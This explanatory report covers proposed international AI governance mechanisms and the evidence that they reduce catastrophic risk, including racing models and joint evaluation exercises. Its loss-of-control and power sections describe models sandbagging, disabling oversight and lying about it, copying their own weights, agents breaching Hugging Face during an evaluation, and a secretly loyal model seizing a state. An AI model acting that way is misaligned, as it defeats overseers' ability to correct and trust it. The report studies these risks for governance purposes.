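# Global AI governance infrastructure and catastrophic risk: the proposed mechanisms and the evidence for them

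## What governance infrastructure is and which risks it is meant to reduce

Global AI governance infrastructure is the standing set of shared rules, bodies that apply them, and cross-border technical tools through which countries could jointly manage the dangers of the most capable AI systems. Its five functions are setting standards, testing models, reporting incidents, verifying that companies and states keep their agreements, and enforcing the rules on those that don't. Parts of it exist today, mostly national and mostly voluntary, but the full set is still a proposal.

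Governance infrastructure has to be standing, because a summit can end in a declaration that every government signs and still leave nothing that anyone could use the following month. Knight argues in *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus* that AI governance lacks infrastructure more than it lacks ideas. The infrastructure she lists includes networks in which governments learn from each other's experiments, trusted channels for sharing news of safety incidents, and independent capacity to evaluate models. She leaves out verification and enforcement, which are harder to agree on but matter most when somebody has a reason to cheat, as somebody might with catastrophic risks.

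Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes or enables harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Most recorded AI harm is not of this kind. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025) reports that documented AI incidents in OECD monitoring data rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Over 60% concerned robustness and digital security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. A governance body might handle all of these well and still do little to reduce the risk of an AI-enabled pandemic.

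### Models, compute and weights

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer chemistry questions and plan a trip. The standard survey of such models and their dangers is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers evidence up to December 2025 and makes no policy recommendations. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the report.

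Training gives a model its abilities by feeding it enormous numbers of examples and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. The first and most computationally intensive stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers then refine the model for particular uses. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars, and training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

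Compute is the processing that those chips do. Engineers measure the total in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and the rate in FLOP per second. A training run on 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would use about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at full speed. A rule with a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore cover it. Compute appeals to regulators because chips are physical and countable. But developers now also improve a model's answers by using more compute each time someone uses the model, so training compute is a weaker guide to a model's abilities than it once was.

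Deployment means putting a model to use, which includes both selling it to the public and using it inside the company that made it. Internal use may start months earlier, and outsiders rarely see it. Usually the company keeps the model's weights on its own servers, where it can watch for abuse and close accounts. If it publishes the weights instead, the model has open weights, and anyone can download, run and alter it. Nobody can recall the copies. At the end of 2025 the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones, so a company that contains a danger by watching its customers may be able to do so for only about that long.

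### One release, five functions

A company planning to train a new frontier model could, for example, be subject to an international standard that lists the dangerous abilities evaluators must look for in any model above a given compute threshold. For each ability, the standard would set a capability threshold, the level at which stricter safeguards begin to apply.

The company trains the model and, eight weeks before launch, gives access to an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The testers find that the model can coach a novice through virus work that used to need a specialist, which crosses the threshold. The company adds filters and at first sells only to customers it has vetted.

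Three months later, a user abroad gets around the filters. The company reports the incident through a shared channel, and within days four competitors have fixed the same weakness in their own models. Meanwhile, inspectors compare the company's declaration of which chips it holds and what work they ran with records from the data centre. They also check whether customers are using the model that the institute tested, and find that the company has quietly replaced it with a stronger version. The member countries fine the company and bar the new version from their markets until it passes the tests.

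A treaty is a binding text that could oblige states to carry out all these functions, but someone would still have to hire the testers. Some of the functions don't need a treaty, since two institutes can agree to share test methods through an exchange of letters. An organisation is a body with staff and a budget, and it may carry out one function or several. In this example, the people who wrote the standard, the testers and the inspectors could work for three different organisations.

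National regulation can cover the same functions, but only as far as one state's power reaches. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a case from the summer of 2026. The US government asked OpenAI to limit the preview of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" so that officials could assess the model's capabilities, and the public release came on 9 July. Testing backed by government pressure worked on an American company, but it would not have reached a developer in Hangzhou.

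A company's own safety policy can look much like the international standard in the story, including its thresholds. Twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025. When Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model that year, it applied a stricter tier of safeguards because it could not rule out that further testing would show a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic made this cautious decision alone. It set the threshold, judged the result and remained free to rewrite the policy. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for anyone else to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk was acceptable.

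### Misuse for weapons or cyberattack

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that is good at laboratory biology. A small group with some training downloads it and removes its refusals, which the developer has no way of noticing. They use the model to plan their work and to find out what went wrong when an experiment fails. Eventually they produce a pathogen that spreads between people and release it, and it reaches several countries before doctors recognise it.

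How much a model adds to such a group's chances is disputed. In one test that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, but success on a written test does not show that the model would help someone grow a virus. Uplift studies are more informative. In these, some participants get an AI model and others only the internet, and both groups attempt harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon. Early studies found little or no effect, but they were small and used models that are now obsolete. A later one found that models without safeguards helped substantially. Sceptics reply that most novices still lack the necessary equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. Researchers cannot settle the dispute by having people try to make a real weapon.

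Standards and testing have to work before the developer publishes the weights. Verification could also help before then, by confirming that the developer removed dangerous material from the training data. After publication, no one can withdraw the model, and a fine punishes the developer without slowing the attackers. Incident reporting can still warn other governments if police or a DNA supplier notice something suspicious. The remaining defences, DNA screening and public health, are outside AI governance.

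Cyberattack leaves more room for late intervention, because attackers often rent closed models. A hostile group could use one to find a flaw in the software that runs hospitals and power stations in a dozen countries, then shut them all down in the same week. Testing before release could show that the model finds such flaws, which gives the software's makers time to repair them. If the group gets access anyway, the company that runs the model may spot the activity on its own servers and warn the targets. In November 2025 one developer reported that an intruder had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of a break-in. No fully autonomous attack was on record at that point.

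### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. This can happen only if a system is able to undermine oversight, tends to use that ability, and is deployed where it has the opportunity.

In one possible chain of events, training leaves a model with a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended. The model detects when it is being tested and behaves well during those tests. Its developer, hurrying to stay ahead of competitors, puts thousands of copies to work on AI research with broad access to the company's computers. Some copies disable the monitoring and move the model's weights to rented servers abroad. By the time staff understand what has happened, they can no longer stop the model by switching off a single machine.

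By 2025, models had taken several of these steps in laboratory tests. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Others scored lower on ability tests when told that a high score would restrict their deployment, and in at least one study a model copied what it took to be its own weights to a new server. But the models of that time lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, and reported that experts disagreed deeply about whether future systems would ever have them.

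That conclusion has become dated since July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026) reports that a UN-backed scientific panel has since cited the breach as a reason for concern about oversight. The break-in falls well short of irrecoverable loss of control, but the agents evaded safeguards on another company's systems rather than in a contrived laboratory set-up.

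Testing is less reliable here than it is against misuse, since the model may behave differently under test. It can also come too late, because a rule that requires evaluation before public release does not cover a model already in use inside the company. A standard would therefore have to cover internal deployment and limit what the copies may access. Incident reporting is very important on this route, because small failures of the same kind probably come first and other developers could learn from them. Later in the chain, verification of compute might reveal a large undeclared workload, and authorities with enforcement powers could require the data centre to shut it down.

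### Conflict and extreme concentration of power

In one scenario, two rival states each back a frontier developer. Intelligence officials in one state become convinced that the other is months from a model that could cripple their defences. They can't see into the rival's data centres, so they assume the worst. Their own developer drops its safety tests to catch up. When that looks too slow, the government bombs the largest data centre of its nuclear-armed rival.

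Power could also concentrate without a war. A few people at a leading developer might secretly train a model to serve them, wait until a country's army and ministries depend on it, and then use it to take control of the country.

There is less evidence for this route than for the others. Bengio and colleagues do not give it its own chapter, but they observe that governments treat AI as a strategic matter and face pressure to skimp on safety when they think others are doing so. This supports the early part of the first chain but is not evidence about bombing. As for secret control, researchers have trained simple hidden objectives into models. It is an open question whether anyone could do this undetected in an important system, and some researchers expect ordinary security measures to prevent it.

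Verification would interrupt the first chain by giving officials evidence when they would otherwise assume the worst. A reporting channel between the two governments could stop them from mistaking an accident for an attack. Standards for who may alter a training run and independent tests for concealed behaviour would help against a hidden loyalty, provided both are applied before any ministry adopts the model. Enforcement is weak here because the government that would have to act may itself be the offender.

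### The claim and its three questions

This report examines the claim that standing international infrastructure for setting standards, testing, reporting, verification and enforcement would make an AI catastrophe less likely. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) make the hopeful case in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, arguing that people have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Arguments about this often treat three separate questions as one.

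Whether the infrastructure could be built depends partly on engineering, such as whether a device can show what a chip has been doing without exposing trade secrets, and partly on politics, since even a perfect device is no use if no government permits it.

A governance mechanism can exist without changing behaviour. For example, companies can report only trivial incidents to an incident channel for years. Even good compliance with an agreement can mislead, because the states that join are often those that already intended to do what it requires. This selection effect affects most evidence from older treaties.

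The change in behaviour may not lower the risk, because every developer might faithfully run a test that misses the danger. Bengio and colleagues found that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how a model behaves in the world, and that evidence on whether current safety practices work is limited. There has been no AI catastrophe, so any assessment of whether the change lowers the risk has to rely on intermediate signs and comparison with other fields.

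The whole claim holds only if all three answers are favorable, so their probabilities multiply. If each has an even chance, given that the earlier ones are favorable, the chance that the whole claim holds is one in eight. Some failures could also do harm. A government that relaxes because it trusts a verification system its rival has learned to fool may be in more danger than one that never had the system.

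## The argument for a global system, premise by premise

The argument for global governance infrastructure has five premises:

1. The worst harms from AI cross borders.
2. Competition leads developers and states to take more risk than they would choose together.
3. National rules alone leave gaps.
4. The five functions of that infrastructure, shared between countries, can change how developers and states behave.
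5. The reduction in risk is larger than the risk the system itself adds.

If the first three premises are true, countries have a problem that none of them can solve alone, but an international system might not solve it either. We can assess those premises largely by reasoning about how AI spreads and how rivals behave, but assessing premises 4 and 5 requires evidence from tests of the mechanisms and from older treaties.

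### Premise 1: the worst harms cross borders

A virus built with an American model's help would spread to Brazil even if Brazil had never allowed the model to be sold there. When the American government decides how strictly to regulate, it has little reason to give Brazilian deaths full weight, and Brazil has no say in the decision. A model that copies itself onto rented servers abroad would likewise endanger countries that have no say in how it is regulated. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that such extreme dangers can lead even rival powers to cooperate, as they did in arms control.

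The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a concrete but mild example of the premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), worries that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned than the one involved in the break-in, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which would be a worldwide economic disaster but well short of mass death.

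Premise 1 is weakest for concentration of power, because a small group that uses AI to seize one country first harms people in that country. It harms people elsewhere only through what it does afterward.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI that makes these scenarios seem likely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but were still "normal", and they object to treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Much of their case is about speed. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, they argue that a powerful technology arrives through invention, innovation and diffusion. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to use it is diffusion,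 which takes far longer. Most generative AI so far counts as invention.

If AI's effects arrive only at the speed of diffusion, existing institutions have time to adapt. Medicines regulators can deal with AI-designed drugs and bank supervisors with AI traders, and the world does not need a new body to monitor AI laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They still saw AI as normal technology in October, when The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) introduced an interview with Narayanan by describing the argument that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for people to have a road map.

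But barriers to adoption slow down careful users much more than reckless ones. A law firm has to satisfy its partners and insurers before it relies on a model, while an attacker needs only one working copy. AI companies also use their own models first, so a model can speed up AI research without anyone outside the company adopting it. Amodei reports that this has begun across the industry. The Hugging Face break-in started inside an evaluation, with no customers involved.

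The disagreement is about which dangerous abilities can kill people only after a slow step. Using a virus as a weapon requires growing it, which is slow, so existing controls on laboratories and materials still matter a lot. Cyberattacks face far fewer obstacles. And even if AI is a normal technology, some normal technologies, such as civil aviation, have international rules.

### Premise 2: rivals take more risk than they would choose together

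*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by employees of frontier AI companies, describes each company and each country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. It had 1,171 employee signatures in July 2026 and gained more later. Baker and colleagues observed in 2025 that lawmakers in the United States and China seemed to be backing off from stricter rules for fear of falling behind the other country.

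A small game shows why two sides might race even if neither wants to. Suppose A and B, which could be companies or states, each choose between being careful and racing. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A and B each do best when both are careful, but worst when they are careful alone, so A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If B is careful with probability *p*, A expects 4*p* from being careful and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from racing. A does better by being careful only if *p* is greater than 2/3. If A gives B a 60% chance of being careful, A expects 2.4 from being careful and 2.6 from racing, so it races. B may reason the same way, in which case both race and get 2 instead of 4.

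Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that states have the same ordering of payoffs because a race endangers the winner too. Cooperation in this game doesn't require punishment, but A needs good evidence that B is being careful, which shared tests or inspectors could supply.

If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for any probability *p*, so A races even if it is certain that B will be careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives the same dilemma for countries by assuming that each one values its capability relative to its rival's. Under that assumption, a country that pauses for safety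 loses security by definition if its rival carries on.

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt may both apply. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) matches the first to capability races and the second to the adoption of safe practices. This seems plausible, since a company might willingly run a common safety test if its competitors did, but still be tempted to cheat on a computing-power limit. The test would then need little more than openness, while the limit would need enforcement.

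It's also possible that there is no prisoner's dilemma. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who are always unsafe earn an expected 68 each over the whole race if nothing goes wrong, against 59 for two who are always safe. The safe pair does better only if the unsafe pair's chance of losing everything is above 9/68, or about 13%. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is tiny will therefore see competition as healthy, and the prisoner's dilemma argument won't persuade them otherwise.

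### What it takes to deter a racer

In the version where the lone racer gets 5, a penalty can remove the incentive to race against a careful rival. If a racer is caught with probability *q* and then loses *L*, racing is worth 5 − *qL* and being careful is worth 4, so racing has no advantage once the expected penalty *qL* reaches 1. With a loss of 4, the probability of detection must be at least 25%. With a loss of 2, it must be at least 50%, and if the loss is below 1, even certain detection isn't enough.

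This is a minimum, because it assumes that A is sure B will be careful. If any racer faces the penalty, whatever the other side does, A should be careful when *p*, the probability that B is careful, is at least 2 − *qL*. With a loss of 4 and a 25% chance of detection, A must be certain that B is careful. If the chance of detection is 37.5%, a 50% chance that B is careful is enough, and if it is 50%, A should be careful regardless of what B is likely to do.

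Between great powers, there may be nobody to collect a fine. The likely punishment is then that the other side resumes racing, which cuts a caught racer's payoff from 5 to 2. With a loss of 3, the probability of detection must be at least one third to deter racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries the same way, with payoffs of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a successful breakout and 1.0 for an open race. The required detection probability is about 32%.

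A 32% detection rate sounds easy to achieve, but a secret breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. Deterrence only means that a government that calculates correctly would not expect to gain from trying. If one success could be catastrophic, the other side will want a much higher detection rate.

The table also leaves out time, and detection can come too late. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a program that starts cheating a year in needs only 8.6 months. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. After two years, the window is down to 5.7 months. Inspections must become more intensive to keep up, and after month 18.9 they cost more than the agreement is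 worth to either country. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, and if monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. Gan chose these inputs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, but the shrinking window should be taken seriously because it follows from growing compute.

Some gains from racing alone are too large for a penalty to offset. If the lone racer expects 20, the expected penalty has to be 16, so a loss of 4 can never be enough. A state that expects permanent military dominance could be in that position, and nobody could penalize it once it dominates. In Gan's model, if any lead is decisive, no finite amount of monitoring deters cheating between two countries at exactly the same level, because the cheat is ahead from the first day.

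The threat to resume racing also has to be believable, and the same danger that makes an agreement attractive can make the threat less believable. When Gan assumes that an open race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the honest country would rather keep waiting than restart, so the threat doesn't deter its rival. The threat works only after about six months of safety research during the pause have made the race survivable enough.

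The table also leaves out that real governments may accuse each other falsely, misjudge their own interests or fail to control their own companies. It doesn't account for the possibility that an agreement makes cheating less rewarding, either. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that good verification would make it harder for a defector to build up a large lead, which would lower the table's payoff of 5 for cheating. Monitoring can make cooperation possible, but both sides racing remains an equilibrium in Gan's model even with monitoring, so the two governments still have to choose to cooperate.

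### Do companies already have reasons to be careful?

The prospect of losing their profits in a disaster might be enough to slow companies down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that share a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's capabilities run ahead of safety research. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms race if the hazard is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and they hold back without any government requiring it. At intermediate hazard levels, either outcome is possible, much as in the assurance game.

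Reputation may also help. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's good practices spread to the others. Amodei asks candidates who accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

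These incentives exist, but they are weaker than the potential harm warrants. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care about a disaster only because it ends their own profits. A company can't lose more than everything it has, and a pandemic would do far more damage than that to the rest of the world, so some levels of risk must be acceptable to the firm but intolerable to the public. Holding back is also harder when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds.

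Some evidence also comes from inside the industry. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), who left Anthropic that year, describes how the belief that a careful company should stay ahead made it easier to justify compromises on safety. It seemed to him that any decision that risked falling behind needed a very strong justification. This is one former employee's account, but Baker and colleagues cite reports from several companies of rushed releases and missed commitments to invest in safety. Amodei grants that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and now wants legislation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doesn't think the industry should police itself.

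Voluntary restraint has so far been small. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that applying the wait throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

### Premise 3: national rules alone leave gaps

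A national rule doesn't bind foreign developers and can't keep out open weights published abroad. Baker and colleagues add that a country that follows a rule alone may put itself at a disadvantage while doing little to reduce the risk. If an uncontrolled system could cause damage everywhere, a careless developer in any country puts every country at risk.

A domestic rule might increase the global risk. Gan tests one rule that slows development just enough to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe under a ceiling, and another that makes researchers work with an older model. For the leading country's own AI, the rules cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65% and 68% respectively. But when a rival is racing, they raise the global probability from 80% to 97% and 87%. Both rules slow the leader when its models are already dangerous, which gives the rival time to catch up with equally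 dangerous models and fewer precautions. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from an AI Futures Project scenario. The figures show that a rule can reduce the risk from one country's AI while raising the global risk, but they shouldn't be read as estimates.

Other domestic rules do well in the same model, however. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the global probability falls from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% for a mutual pause of the same length. A leader that pauses alone for longer than 12 months is overtaken, but two countries that pause together can continue for 24 months and reach 7%. Even that depends on the generous assumption that the first country to build AI better than human scientists in every field ends the danger for both. If the other country still has to go through the same dangerous period afterwards, the 24-month mutual pause leaves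 the probability at 79%.

The case for domestic rules is stronger than advocates of a global system tend to admit. Only a few companies lead AI development, most of them American, and the US government has shown that it can stop them. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks. Amodei's proposed law would require outside testing of frontier models, let the government block dangerous ones, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. He also wants coordination with China, but most of his plan could go ahead without it.

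Lifland objects that the 60–90 day wait would gain too little time. He expects that, if it began in January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Domestic rules might nearly suffice if one year is enough, but they can't if making AI safe takes five.

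An agreement between the United States and China would close most of that gap, and two parties can agree more easily than 190. The AI Futures Project wants a verified slowdown between the two countries, although Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project would make this part of a deal among all the major powers. A bilateral agreement would still need common definitions, a way to count chips and a way to respond to cheating, so it would be a small piece of governance infrastructure rather than an alternative to it. Premise 3 is no reason to insist on universal membership from the start. But a two-country deal would weaken as developers elsewhere caught up with the abilities it restricted, which might not take long because open models are so close behind the best closed ones.

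## Common standards and testing before release

Countries that sign any agreement to hold back dangerous models need a shared way to identify them. The usual proposal is pre-deployment evaluation, or testing a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before release. Governments have practised parts of this together since 2024, and companies also run such tests on their own.

People use "testing" to mean several different things. A standard is a rule, written in advance, about what to measure, how to measure it and what follows from the result. An evaluation is the measurement. An audit is an outsider's check on whether a company did what a standard or its own policy required, so an auditor might read access logs and interview staff without querying the model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step.

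An evaluation might find that a model failed to break into a test network. A safety case would also have to give reasons to think that the model would fail against a real hospital, and explain what would limit the damage if those reasons were wrong. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls such arguments an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

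### From a named threat to a release decision

Suppose several countries worry that a criminal group with ordinary skills could use a model to shut down hospitals. This scenario is specific enough to test for, whereas "dangerous in cybersecurity" is too vague. The group cannot find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software, so the countries set the capability threshold at a model that can do this without expert help.

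OpenAI's safety policy has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet it.

Testers can't attack a real hospital, so they often use a capture-the-flag task instead, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Such a test may lack construct validity, meaning that it measures the wrong thing, for instance because the model saw the solutions in training. Even a test that measures the right thing may lack external validity, meaning that its conditions are so artificial that the result doesn't carry over to a real network.

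Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance, which they call capability elicitation. A model that succeeds at a task in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and criminals can try many more times than that. Testing it with only one attempt per task would make it look much less capable.

Such testing requires access to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on an existing standard for outside evaluators. They must at least be able to put any question to the model, and ideally they can also examine its internal workings. They also need enough computing power and time, and control over their methods and how they present the results. Cyber testers often want a version with reduced safeguards, because they can't measure an ability that the model refuses to use, but reducing safeguards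 makes the test itself hazardous. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards to allow this kind of measurement.

If the model crosses the threshold, the testers check the safeguards by trying to get around the filters and finding out whether an outsider could steal the weights. Someone must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because test scores alone can't determine that. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes how OpenAI isolated its test environments for Astra, restricted network and tool access, strengthened protection of the weights and expanded monitoring. OpenAI released the model in September. Outsiders could follow these steps, but they had little means of checking whether the safeguards were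 enough.

The release decision may be to launch, launch with limits, delay or cancel. France's national evaluation institute advises evaluators to settle beforehand which decision a test will inform and what results would change the next step, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Otherwise, even an alarming score may not affect the decision.

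The last step is recognition, where one country accepts another's test result without repeating the test. Before Brazil accepted a British result, for example, its officials would need to know exactly which version of the model was tested and how, and they would want to rerun a sample of the tests. However, Canada's institute, which argues for transparency in general, would withhold test questions about weapons because publishing them could help attackers and let developers train models on the answers. Recognition would therefore depend partly on trusting tests that the recognising country hasn't seen.

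### The International Network's joint tests

The body closest to running such a system is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, then changed its mandate and name a year later at a meeting in San Diego, dropping the word "safety".

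The Network has published three joint exercises.

| Exercise | Models tested | Languages | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one of three tests | School maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | 10 | Responses to harmful requests |
| July 2025 | Two unnamed models in each of two strands | 9, in one strand | Agents asked to commit fraud or leak data; hacking tasks |

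In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers gave the same model the same school maths problems and used the same general prompting method. Singapore scored it at 89.9% and the United States at 96.4%. The teams shared their code and traced the gap to differences in how they extracted answers from the model's output and how long they let it reason (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). After they corrected for these differences, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

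A bug caused that disagreement. The disagreement over reading comprehension was harder to remove, because each institute had made a defensible choice about how much to help the model with its instructions. The American institute scored the model at 82.7, the Singaporean at 77.5 and the British at 73.3. If a standard had set a threshold at 80, the model would have exceeded it only in the American test. A shared threshold therefore means little unless countries also agree on how hard testers must try to get the best performance from a model.

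The second exercise used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. On average, human annotators judged 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's acceptable. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of the attempts to override its instructions.

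A third model also graded the responses, and it disagreed with the human graders in 18.9% of the Japanese cases and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. In a typical disagreement, the response opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the model passed it. The human graders also had difficulty deciding what counts as harm. Canadian annotators pointed out that a prompt about infringing the copyright of *The Waste Land* tested nothing in Canada, because the copyright expired there in 2016.

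Agents did much worse in the third exercise. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. Refusing a harmless task also counted as a failure, as did some technical breakdowns, so the first model did not necessarily do harm in the 54% of tasks it failed. Each language had 156 tasks, run once, so sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way when the pass rate is near half. One automated judge disagreed with humans in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%.

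The hacking strand was the most relevant to catastrophic risk. The British, Australian and EU teams ran two models on 40 professional-level tasks and 79 easier ones. The choice of task set affected success far more than the wording of instructions or the available tools, and doubling the models' working budget hardly helped. On the easier set, the two models solved 49% and 57% of the tasks only some of the time, so a tester who ran each task once could easily have missed something a model could do.

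These exercises were about methods, as the institutes said. The institutes did find errors that one working alone might have missed. But the named models were already public, most of the subjects had little to do with mass death or loss of control, and no release depended on the outcome. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no published exercise after the July 2025 one. They also found that the institutes leading each exercise ran the models, and that no runs by Kenya or Canada are documented. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, which Singapore then ran and scored with its own tools. Adan and colleagues can't tell whether Kenya chose this role. Either way, a country can help decide what is tested without gaining the means to check the results.

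In July 2026 the Network completed its first guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It gives sensible instructions for choosing existing tests, eliciting a model's abilities and checking automated graders against humans. But it excludes tests of safeguards and agents, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, tests of how a model tends to behave, and guidance on interpreting results. An evaluator who followed it perfectly would still lack agreed methods for much of the hospital example. The Network plans to cover agents next.

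### The Seoul commitments and the EU code

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The Chinese signatories (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI) had not.

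Counting the companies that followed their frameworks is much harder than checking whether they met their deadlines, because test results and records of decisions mostly stay inside the companies. The companies were supposed to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then, missed its own three-month target for the final version, and finished in August. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six governance arrangements and finds that voluntary company commitments have the weakest institutional design, though they are also what governs the most capable systems in practice. In November 2026, nine governments and nine companies promised in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) to build a common evaluation framework on such commitments.

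The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, dated July 2025, goes further because companies can sign it to show that they comply with a law, the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and addresses risks including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. A signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report on such a model before putting it on the European market and must normally let independent evaluators test it. The NAAIMES guide notes that the code requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and the reading-comprehension scores show that reproducibility alone is hard to achieve.

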